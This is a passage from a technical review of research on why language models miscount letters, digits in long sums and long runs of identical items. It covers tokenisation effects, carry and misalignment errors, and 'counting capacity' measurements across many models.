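Word frequency had almost no correlation with errors (−0.05 to 0.02), although a model should have had far more opportunities to learn the spelling of common words. Kaushal and Mahowald similarly found that letters were no easier to detect in frequent tokens. Errors were much more strongly correlated with repetition, which Fu and colleagues measured by subtracting the number of different letters in a word from its length (10 − 8 = 2 for "strawberry"). The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. The scoring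 rule probably strengthens both correlations, because a longer word has more counts to get wrong.

In their most useful comparison, which avoids that problem, Fu and colleagues took letters that occur exactly twice in a word and separated the cases where both were in one token from those where they were in two. If a model represented which letters each token contains, but not how many of each, and added perfectly, it would count the two r's in "berry" as one but get the right total when the r's were in separate tokens. The error rates were similar in both cases, so they conclude that the errors come mainly from counting rather than tokenization.

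The direction of the errors also fits poorly with the popular explanation that models cannot see the letters inside tokens. When a letter occurred two or three times, wrong answers were usually too low, as this explanation predicts. But when it occurred once, most models' wrong answers were usually too high, whereas a model that had missed the letter should have answered zero. The models also rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. Their internal representations seem to have captured fairly well which letters a word contained, but not how many times each occurred.

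That doesn't quite rule out tokenisation as a cause. Fu and colleagues also mention that models may tend to answer zero or one out of habit, much as the small Mistral model may have favoured 1 in CharBench. Such a habit would produce similar error rates for doubled letters whether or not they share a token. It could also hide real gaps in the model's knowledge of spelling, because "one" is usually right.

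### Giving the model single letters

If models miscount because tokens hide the letters, splitting the word into single letters should fix the miscounts. Two groups tried this in 2024 and got opposite results.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested GPT-4o and eight open models on 500 English words. GPT-4o scored 82 percent at counting how often a letter occurs in a word, and the open models scored between 27 and 61 percent. Xu and Ma tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a more controlled test, they left the text unchanged and forced the tokeniser to split the word into single-letter tokens. Neither change consistently helped, and some models did worse. They concluded that tokenisation does not explain the miscounts.

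Xu and Ma also rejected two other popular explanations. The first is that models have seen too little text at the level of letters. To test this, they gave models film reviews and other short texts written as separate characters and asked whether each was positive or negative. Accuracy dropped only slightly. But this test shows only that a model can assemble letters into words, and counting letters requires it to take words apart. The second explanation, from a theoretical paper by Yehudai and colleagues, is that a model's vectors are too small to keep track of many different letters. Xu and Ma varied the number of different letters in a word while keeping its length fixed and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3, but accuracy fell as words grew longer than about ten letters.

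In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) used random strings made from two letters instead of words. They wrote each string in four formats, which lead the tokeniser to group the letters or keep them apart. They asked the model to give the count either directly or after writing out a running count step by step. These are GPT-4o mini's accuracies at counting the letter a, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

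| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| a b b a | 46% | 58% | 8% | 11% |
| a, b, b, a | 56% | 55% | 10% | 28% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

When the model wrote out its steps, the format that clearly gives each letter its own token raised accuracy on short strings from 46 to 97 percent. Without steps, separating the letters raised accuracy by 16 to 26 points on short strings and hardly at all on long ones. Every wrong answer on the long unseparated strings was too low, as the popular explanation predicts, but some were too high once the letters were separated.

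Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 51 percent on long unseparated strings to 91 percent with commas. Adding the quotation marks then lowered its score slightly, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens made its written steps too long.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when letters were in separate tokens, GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones (z more accurately than e, and b more accurately than a). Fu and colleagues had also found more errors on common letters, which they attributed to those letters repeating more often. That can't explain a gap in random strings, where neither letter is more common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of common letters also carry other information (the letter "a" is also a word), which could make them harder to match.

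### Why the studies disagree

Researchers still disagree. *StringLLM* (2024) argues that tokens contain too little information about characters, and Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, name tokenisation as a key factor in letter-counting failures. Uzan and Pinter tried to settle the question and got a different answer for each kind of task.

Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies used different kinds of strings. Xu and Ma used real words, whose spelling a model has had many chances to learn. A tokeniser cuts "abaababb" into fragments that rarely appear in ordinary text, so a model has had little chance to learn their letters. Tokenisation should therefore affect counting more in random strings than in words, and on the whole it does.

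Whether the model can write out its steps also matters. A model has to identify the letters in the tokens and then total them, and a failure at either step can make the answer wrong. Without written steps, GPT-4o mini cannot total a string of 35 letters in any format, so separating the letters barely helps. Written steps make totalling easier, so the spelling of the tokens becomes the main obstacle. This would explain why separators and written steps help much more together than either does alone. It would also explain why written steps made results slightly worse for long unseparated strings, since a running count helps little if the model skips letters.

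This doesn't explain everything. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, separators helped on short strings even without written steps, while Xu and Ma saw no consistent gain on words of similar or shorter length. The two studies used different models, and most of Xu and Ma's were fairly small. Uzan and Pinter also object that added characters make the input longer and less like the text a model learned from, so a null result could mean that the benefit of visible letters and the harm of an unfamiliar format cancelled out. Forcing single-letter tokens has the same problem, because models seldom see ordinary words in that form.

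The studies also measure different aspects of tokenisation. Uzan and Pinter measured the number of tokens and their length, Fu and colleagues looked at whether two letters share a token, and Zhang and colleagues changed the tokens themselves. None directly measures whether the model has learned how a particular token is spelled. A better experiment would first have the model spell each token on its own, then compare its counts for words whose tokens it had all spelled correctly with its counts for other words. If the errors were mostly in words with tokens the model had misspelled, the popular explanation would be right for that model. If they were just as common in words whose tokens it could spell, the problem would lie in counting or in using the spelling to count.

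### Newer models

There is less systematic evidence about newer models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports the mistakes mentioned earlier, which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made on altered strawberry questions. These come from a handful of deliberate attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how often the models make such mistakes.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested a related skill, which is forming words from a restricted set of letters. They gave GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and five Qwen3 models 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. Across 39 combinations of model and settings, 18 of them without a reasoning trace, no final answer contained a word with a letter outside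 the given seven. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that older models rarely reported letters that weren't there, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't tell which letters are in a word.

Finding the words was harder. GPT-5-mini found 68 percent of the valid words at its best setting, and the best Qwen3 model found 23 percent. Nearly all the combinations missed "data", "loll" and "acai", which more than 80 percent of human players found, some with the game's hints. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models favour words with typical-looking spellings. The puzzles don't require counting how many times a letter occurs, though, so a model could do well on them and still miscount the l's in "loll".

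## Digit strings: how addition errors expose the size of number tokens

The evidence on letters is mixed partly because it is hard to know how well a model has learned a particular token's spelling. Numbers are easier to study. Most recent tokenisers split them by a simple rule, either into single digits or into groups of up to three, so researchers can predict where errors caused by the tokens should appear. A wrong fifty-digit sum also contains much more information than a wrong letter count.

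In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) generated 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked six models to write only the sum of each pair. They scored the replies leniently, removing commas and taking whichever run of digits was closest to the correct sum.

Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. But some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short script. Its remaining errors came from not using a script or from miscopying the result.

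Two kinds of error, misalignment and close carry errors, account for most of the mistakes.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors of the two kinds | Most common shift in misalignment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 (inferred) | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Varied, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (inferred) | 92.4% | 1 place |
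| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (inferred) | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

### Numbers in the wrong columns

A *misalignment error* is the result of adding two numbers with one of them in the wrong columns. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006.

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum after a shift of up to ten places in either direction. An answer to this problem beginning with 567900 would count. They checked only the first six digits because a model that has made one error tends to make more. There are 20 possible shifts and about a million six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002 percent of the time. Wrong answers aren't random, but chance could hardly explain the more than 8,000 matches they found.

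If a model loses its place by one token, the size of the shift should equal the number of digits in a token. This happened in five of the six models. The one-place shifts are weak evidence by themselves, since they are the simplest slip for any method of adding. The three-place shifts are more informative. They could in principle come from the commas in long numbers, but Gemini and Gemma were presumably trained on plenty of numbers with commas too, and they typically shift by one.

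GPT-5's errors also point to the size of its tokens. Its tokeniser splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in the last token. A ten-digit number therefore becomes three full tokens and a fourth with one digit. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three, especially for long numbers. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell every three digits, but those of the Gemini and Gemma models did not.

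### Moving the token boundaries

This is still a correlation, because the six models differ in many ways besides their tokenisers. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had already changed the tokens while keeping the model the same. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight worked examples and then asked the models to add numbers of seven to nine digits, written either plain or with commas. The commas force the tokeniser to group the digits from the right.

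| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left (plain) | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| From the right (commas) | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

The table shows why commas might help. With grouping from the right, the last token of the sum covers the same three places as the last tokens of the two numbers, and so on to the left. With grouping from the left, an extra digit in the sum puts its tokens out of line with those of the numbers. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of 400 problems right when the sum was longer than either number, compared with about 94 percent when the sum was no longer than the longer number. On the longer sums, apart from a few malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three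 digits right and the fourth wrong, so the errors began where the second token did.

Singh and Strouse also tested whether commas help because they make a number look more familiar or because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Familiarity doesn't seem to be the reason, since spaces, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Separators that grouped the digits from the left added just as many tokens as those that helped, but they didn't improve the results, so extra computation doesn't seem to explain the benefit either.

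Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, repeated the comma test with 300 sums per model. Accuracy rose from 68 to 98 percent for Llama 3 70B but only from 94 to 98.3 percent for GPT-4o, so better models seem to depend less on the grouping. Some developers now group digits from the right by default, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason.

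These experiments show that token boundaries cause errors, but the errors may not come only from reading the question, because a model also writes its answer in tokens. Given a problem without commas, GPT-3.5 improved less when it added commas only to its answer than when it first rewrote the whole problem with commas. The grouping therefore seems to matter in both the question and the answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of input and output tokens by training small models on three-digit sums. Models that wrote the sum one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, whether they read each number as single digits or as one token. Models that wrote the whole sum as one token learned less reliably. They conclude that the output tokens cause the effect. However, in the five best runs of each type, models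 that wrote the sum as one token averaged 99 percent if they read single digits and 85 percent if they read each number as one token, so the input tokens probably matter too.

### Carries that depend on later digits

Long addition works from right to left. When a column adds up to ten or more, it carries 1 to the column on its left. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the first digit before any of the digits on which the carry depends.

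Bie and colleagues call a carry close when a column's total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. In a *close carry error*, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units total 12, so the tens total 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds. An answer that starts with 3 leaves out this carry. In 256 + 142 = 398, the tens total 9, so there is no carry to the hundreds, and an answer that starts with 4 includes one by mistake. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

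Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. This is enough to get the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 is over ten whatever the units are. It fails for 147 + 255, because 4 + 5 is 9 and the tens carry only if the units do. Carries can also cascade, as in 4,445 + 5,555 = 10,000, where the first digit depends on the last column.

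Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were tested on five sets of 100 sums with different carries. Both models struggled with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, including the set with no carries. In these sums, the first digit depends on whether the last digits produce a carry. Linear probes suggest that the models have little information about the last digit of a three-digit sum when they are about to write the first. At that point, the probes could identify the last digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

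The paper calculates that a model that looked one column ahead, and guessed when the digits there added up to 9, would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that all 19 possible digit sums are equally common, but a tenth of random digit pairs add up to 9, so the figure should be about 95 percent. Gemma scored 97 to 98 percent, so it probably does a little better than guessing in those cases.

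Carry errors can also reveal token boundaries. Llama 3 writes a six-digit sum as two three-digit tokens. For 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write "223" before the second token, but the carry it needs starts in the tens column. In sums like this, its accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first token. Singh and Strouse found the same with GPT-3.5. When they wrote the numbers with commas, it made 25 errors in 1,300 problems, and 24 of them were off by one in the last digit of a token.

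In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) describe a rival explanation, proposed by Wen and colleagues, in which a model makes a noisy, continuous estimate of the carry and rounds it down. For 147 + 255, the carry into the hundreds is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so a small error could take it below 1 and lose the carry. For 147 + 293 it is 1.40, so a small error wouldn't matter. The two explanations differ on sums such as 151 + 252 = 403. The tens digits add up to 10, so looking one column ahead is enough to find the carry, but the noisy estimate is centered on 1.03 and could easily fall below 1. Bie and colleagues count both kinds of close carry together, so their totals don't show which explanation is right.

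### Do carry errors happen independently?

If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, regardless of the others, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. Suppose p, the chance that the model gets a close carry wrong, is 2 percent. A 20-digit sum has about four close carries, so the model would get 92 percent of such sums right (0.98⁴). A 100-digit sum has about 20, which lowers accuracy to 67 percent. The same arithmetic applies to independent errors in a series of written steps.

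To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry. Because p was fitted to the same sums, this tests where the errors fall, not whether the formula predicts accuracy for other values of n.

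Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that assuming independent errors for each output token fit their data poorly. They propose instead that small errors in attention accumulate with length until they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100 percent for short inputs and then falls. Their formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro until they made that model follow a fixed procedure, and they suspect the model had been using different procedures for different lengths.

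The two findings are compatible. The carry formula leaves out misalignment errors, and a single misplaced number can make digits wrong throughout the answer. Wrong digits in the full set of answers are therefore far from independent. Misalignment also caused most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, which may partly explain why its accuracy was so erratic.

### Undisclosed tokenisers and newer models

The link to tokens is less certain for models whose tokenisers are not public. Bie and colleagues inferred Claude Opus 4.1's tokeniser from Anthropic's token counter, which adds one token for every three digits, plus one for any left over. The count is the same whichever end the grouping starts from, but when Buckley asked Claude 3 models to copy "1000" under a limit on output length, the reply broke off after "1", which suggests grouping from the right. If Claude Opus 4.1 still groups digits this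 way, its tokens always line up by place value, and its three-place shifts must have a different cause from the errors Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5. Claude might, for example, lose track of a whole token.

Models with single-digit tokens also tended to make more misalignment errors overall. So although token size seems to predict how far a number shifts, longer tokens may make shifts rarer. Models with the same kind of tokens don't always make the same errors. When Bolton and colleagues tested multiplication, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance. Gemma 4 E2B, which also uses single-digit tokens, showed no such pattern.

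All the models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little comparable evidence about newer ones. Ni's 2026 survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists adding large integers among the elementary tasks that frontier models get wrong. But in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 multiplication questions correctly, including one with two nine-digit numbers. The questions were only seven problems asked five times each, and the numbers had regular digit patterns, such as 123,456,789. The error rates from 2025 probably overstate how often current models fail, but a few multiplications can't show how these models would do on 100-digit sums.

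A model can add random numbers perfectly and still have a limit on how far it can carry. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models that read each digit separately. In all ten attempts, the modified model made no errors on a test of 3,000 random sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. Yet the agent reported that a run of five to eight consecutive columns whose digits add up to 9 could make it fail. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains a run of five such columns, so researchers have to construct these sums deliberately to find the failure.

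## Long runs of identical items: the length at which the count is lost

A list such as "a, a, a, a" avoids most of the problems that tokens cause in counting letters and digits. The model doesn't have to spell anything, and every item normally takes the same number of tokens, so a wrong count probably comes from the running total or the readout. Researchers can also make such lists as long as they like to measure how far a model can count before it loses the total.

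### Why averaging makes long runs hard

Because attention averages, the number of identical items can only affect its result through something else in the input, such as a marker at the start of the text. Suppose the last position gives equal weight to one marker and to each of n identical items. The marker's weight is

weight = 1/(n + 1)

A later layer could in principle work out n from this weight, but each extra item changes the weight less than the one before. Going from 50 to 51 items lowers it by about 0.00038, while going from 500 to 501 lowers it by about 0.000004, roughly 95 times less.

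Computers store such numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The weights for 189 and 190 items round to the same number in bfloat16, and so do the weights for 498 to 501 items. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, is eight times more precise, so two lengths first share a weight at about 1,460 items. These lengths are not predictions for real models, because attention weights are rarely equal and software often calculates them more precisely than it stores vectors.

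In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result, called representational collapse. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the token vectors are bounded and information about position fades to nothing with distance, the final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. At finite precision the vectors eventually coincide, so the model gives both sequences the same count, and at least one of the answers is wrong. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about position may not always hold for rotary encoding, the method most current models use.

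Measurements in "Transformers Need Glasses!" suggest that a model can lose the count even in fairly short runs. At around 50 ones, the final vectors for n ones and n + 1 ones in the open model Gemma 7B differed by little more than the limit of numerical precision. With other digits mixed in, the vectors stayed distinct up to longer lengths. When Gemini 1.5 was asked to count ones, its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100.

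Rounding can also make a model lose extra items as it adds up their contributions. If a computer adds 1 repeatedly in bfloat16 and rounds after every step, the total is exact up to 256 and then stops growing, because the format cannot represent 257 and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, proved that some transformers reach such a point in every layer. After that, further repeats leave the scores of all possible next tokens exactly unchanged, and making the model wider doesn't help. The proof assumes this order of addition and covers only models whose sole information about position is an attention penalty that stops changing beyond some distance. It doesn't cover models with rotary encoding, although the small ones that Guo and colleagues trained also failed to copy long identical strings.

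*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analysed two ways a one-layer model could count a given token. The model could give every vocabulary entry its own direction, so that the combined vector works as a histogram, but this needs at least as many dimensions as vocabulary entries. Alternatively, the last position could attend only to the c matching tokens, giving each a weight of 1/c, and the feed-forward part could convert 1/c back to c. To do this accurately, the feed-forward part has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. For a list of only a's and commas, the limit on length matters, while the limit on vocabulary hardly does.

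How far a model can count may also depend on its training. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 50 tokens, and the models' errors rose steeply on longer lists. Chang and Bisk compared several kinds of network in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024). Traditional recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a stored state, easily kept counting beyond the lengths they were trained on. Transformers could do so only with help from their position encodings.

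Transformers in general can still do some kinds of counting. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's. Checking such a condition is different from stating an exact number. Guo and colleagues also designed a two-layer transformer that stores each position's distance from a marker as remainders after division by small primes. Together, the remainders for 5, 7, 11 and 13 identify every number below 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13), and the trained version copied strings almost perfectly up to about that length.

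### Measuring counting capacity

Theory therefore allows a wide range of limits, so we have to test an existing model to learn how far it can count. Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They told each model to return a single integer and asked, 'How many occurrences of "a" are in this sequence?' The sequence followed, with a comma and a space between the items. They started with one item and asked about each length once, in ascending order, until the model had clearly lost count or reached 3,000 items. The models had no tools, and only an exact answer counted as right.

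The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of the limit. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model got some longer list right after its first mistake. (There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models with reasoning both on and off.) They instead looked for the length that best divides the record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. For each possible cut, let p₁ be the share of exact answers up to that length and p₂ the share beyond it. The probability of the whole record is then

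p₁^(right before) × (1 − p₁)^(wrong before) × p₂^(right after) × (1 − p₂)^(wrong after)

The *counting capacity* is the cut that maximizes this probability, provided p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Dai and Fan report a capacity only if two rates fit the record clearly better than one does.

Suppose a model is right at every length up to 89 except 37 and 62, and wrong at every length from 90 to 110 except 100. Its counting capacity is 89. The model is right at 98 percent of lengths up to that cut and 5 percent of those beyond it, and a cut at 89 makes this record about ten billion times as probable as a cut at 100 would. A cut at 36, just before the first mistake, is not allowed because the model still gets 70 percent of the longer lists right. Lucky guesses have little effect on this measure, since a model that always gives the same number is right at only one length.

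### Capacities from 2 to 627 items

Every model with a clear result lost count well before the ceiling. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Some measurements gave only a lower bound because the model ran out of room for output before it had clearly lost count. These are some of the results:

| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 |
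| GPT-4o | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | 179 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 518 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 618 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning on | 627 |

Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 items, but its successor reached only 158. The median capacity rose from 35 items for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, a factor of 1.6, while the amount of text that models accept grew by a factor of about 80. The 2023 group has only four models, and the median for 2024 was 27, so measured from 2024, capacity roughly doubled in two years. Either way, it grew far more slowly than the amount of text models accept. Turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity. The study doesn't include models newer than the generation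 of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### A sharp and mostly repeatable limit

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual loss of precision look like a threshold, but the real models' accuracy fell more sharply than it would if random error grew in proportion to the count. The invented model with a random error of 3 percent falls from 80 to 20 percent accuracy between lists of about 13 and 66 items, a fivefold increase in length. That ratio is the same for any size of proportional error. GPT-5.4 fell from 80 to 20 percent between 205 and 216 items, and Claude Fable 5 between 313 and 345. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the most gradual fall among the models with repeated scans, did so between 93 and 134. The median width of the fall was about a tenth of the capacity, whereas proportional error would make it about twice the capacity.

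Repeated scans gave similar limits. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times each, starting at about 80 percent of the capacity measured earlier. For nine models, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 6 percent of capacity. OpenAI's o3, for instance, gave 103, 103, 102, 102 and 101. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied the most, although it was the only one set to always choose the most probable token. Its five new scans gave capacities from 370 to 424, compared with 320 in the original.

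These repeats probably understate the scatter, because a scan that starts near the limit can't detect an earlier collapse. When Dai and Fan started from short lists, Gemini 3.7 Flash's measured capacity ranged from 290 to 394, and one repeat for Claude Sonnet 5 gave 64 instead of 89. They conclude that scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent. A difference of that size between two models could therefore be scatter, but the gap between 12 and 618 is far too large for that.

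A model's capacity and wrong answers can together also identify it, much as the list-counting errors did in Ait Hou and colleagues' study. Dai and Fan tested a company that resold access to models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. Their scans of eight Claude names all found capacities of 460 to 480 and nearly identical answers, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. Results for the GPT and Grok names matched one small OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it was serving a single Opus-class model under the Claude names and the small model under the others.

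### Errors of exactly one hundred

The wrong answers beyond the limit follow two patterns. Some are off by a constant amount, so they rise with the true count. Most of these are off by one to five items, but on lists of more than about a hundred items, many are off by exactly 50 or 100. Other answers stay at the same round number whatever the true count, as when Gemini 1.5 repeatedly answers 100.

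Beyond the limit, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for a list of 297. The last digit was right in 49 of its 56 replies, though the whole number was right in only nine. The model evidently still had accurate information about the list but had lost one hundred from the count.

One possible cause is the way the model writes numbers. If it picks the wrong token for the first digit, the answer could be off by a hundred even though the internal count is right. Dai and Fan tested this by asking for the count in English words, as four digits separated by spaces, or as the last digit alone. Seven model configurations followed these instructions well enough to compare.

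The limit didn't move in a consistent direction. With number words, capacity was between 0.80 and 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00. Gemini 3.7 Flash also kept making the same error. Its count was exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 wrong answers in number words and in 42 of 58 in spaced digits. "One hundred ninety-seven" and "0 1 9 7" have little in common as tokens, so the error must arise before the model writes its final answer. When Gemini had to give only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on lists of up to 479 items, far beyond its usual limit.

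But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, typically for about 1,800 tokens in this test. It could undercount by a hundred during that reasoning, for instance by skipping a block of items, and then report the same wrong total in any format. A model that answers immediately would be a better test, but none of those in the experiment made hundred-item errors. The closest evidence comes from Gemma 4 26B, which did answer immediately. Its most common error was an answer ten too low, both in digits (11 of 49 errors) and in words (14 of 42).

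### Changing the symbol and the separator

If a model had a general counter for items, it should count any symbol equally well. To test this, Dai and Fan gave 16 models lists in eleven item formats, varying either the counted symbol or the separator. The table shows five formats for six of the models.

| Model | a, with commas | b, with commas | A Chinese character, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
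|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 292 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 301 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 214 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 89 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 64 | 65 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The model accounted for 77 percent of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the format for 6 percent. The remaining 18 percent (the figures are rounded) came from scatter between scans and from formats that affect some models more than others. The models also stayed in roughly the same order from one format to the next.

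The 6 percent attributed to format understates its importance because it includes only effects that the models share. Section signs cut capacity to a third or less in five models but changed it by no more than 6 percent in three, and most of that difference is counted in the remaining 18 percent. The model's share is also large partly because the 16 models are so different. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39 percent of the variation and the format for 30 percent.

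The number of tokens per item doesn't explain the changes either, accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation within each of the 16 models. In one model, section signs added a tenth of a token per item but reduced capacity by three quarters.

### Copying the list and doing a second task

Perhaps the models keep track of the items but fail to turn them into a number. To test this, Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the list into a tool instead of counting it. One model, with a counting capacity of 352, copied up to 420 items correctly. On longer lists it left out blocks of items, in round numbers, so its copies were 50 to 200 items short. The other had a counting capacity of only 89 but copied up to 448 items correctly. On longer lists it repeated items, and its copies were up to 475 items too long.

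Guo and colleagues found similar failures in frontier models, which copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes stopped early or ran on when the text contained long repeats. The last few letters usually show where to continue in random text, but they are the same everywhere in a run of a's, so the model needs some other way to determine when to stop. Copying doesn't require the model to produce a number, so producing one can't be the whole problem. But the gap between copying and counting was 1.2-fold in one model and fivefold in the other, which suggests that the two tasks don't share a single limit.

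Models that lose count can still complete some long tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of 89 but could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "one word points to another". Each link has its own words, so the model can use them to find its place again, which it can't do in a list of identical items.

Dai and Fan also asked two models to do a second task before counting, and compared the results with those from prompts of similar length that required little work. Following a chain of links lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67 percent of its usual value in five scans, while the comparison prompts left it at 90 to 93 percent. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81 percent, but this was not clearly different from the 91 percent for a prompt of similar length. Another task seemed to reduce both models' capacity by about a third in single scans,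 but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the scans.

This is weaker evidence than the original paper offered. In the May 2026 version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan reported that reasoning and coding questions made GPT-5.4 mini count worse, and concluded that these tasks compete with counting for the same limited resource. They also proposed that models count with a finite number of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers. The current version treats a shared resource as only one possible explanation.

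### Which explanations fit

Accuracy collapses too sharply to fit a steady loss of precision, which would make it decline over a much wider range of lengths. The collapse better fits an explanation like the one Raju and Netrapalli proposed for addition, in which small errors don't change the answer until they cross a threshold. That explanation would still need to account for why the threshold differs so much between models and formats.

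Collapse through rounding can explain why an answer stops rising, since a model that can't distinguish 300 items from 400 must give the same answer for both. This pattern resembles the answers that stay at one round number. Rounding doesn't explain Gemini's answers that remain exactly 100 too low, because these still rise by one with each new item. Limited precision alone also doesn't explain why a different separator reduces Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity from 370 to 42, since the number format presumably stays the same.

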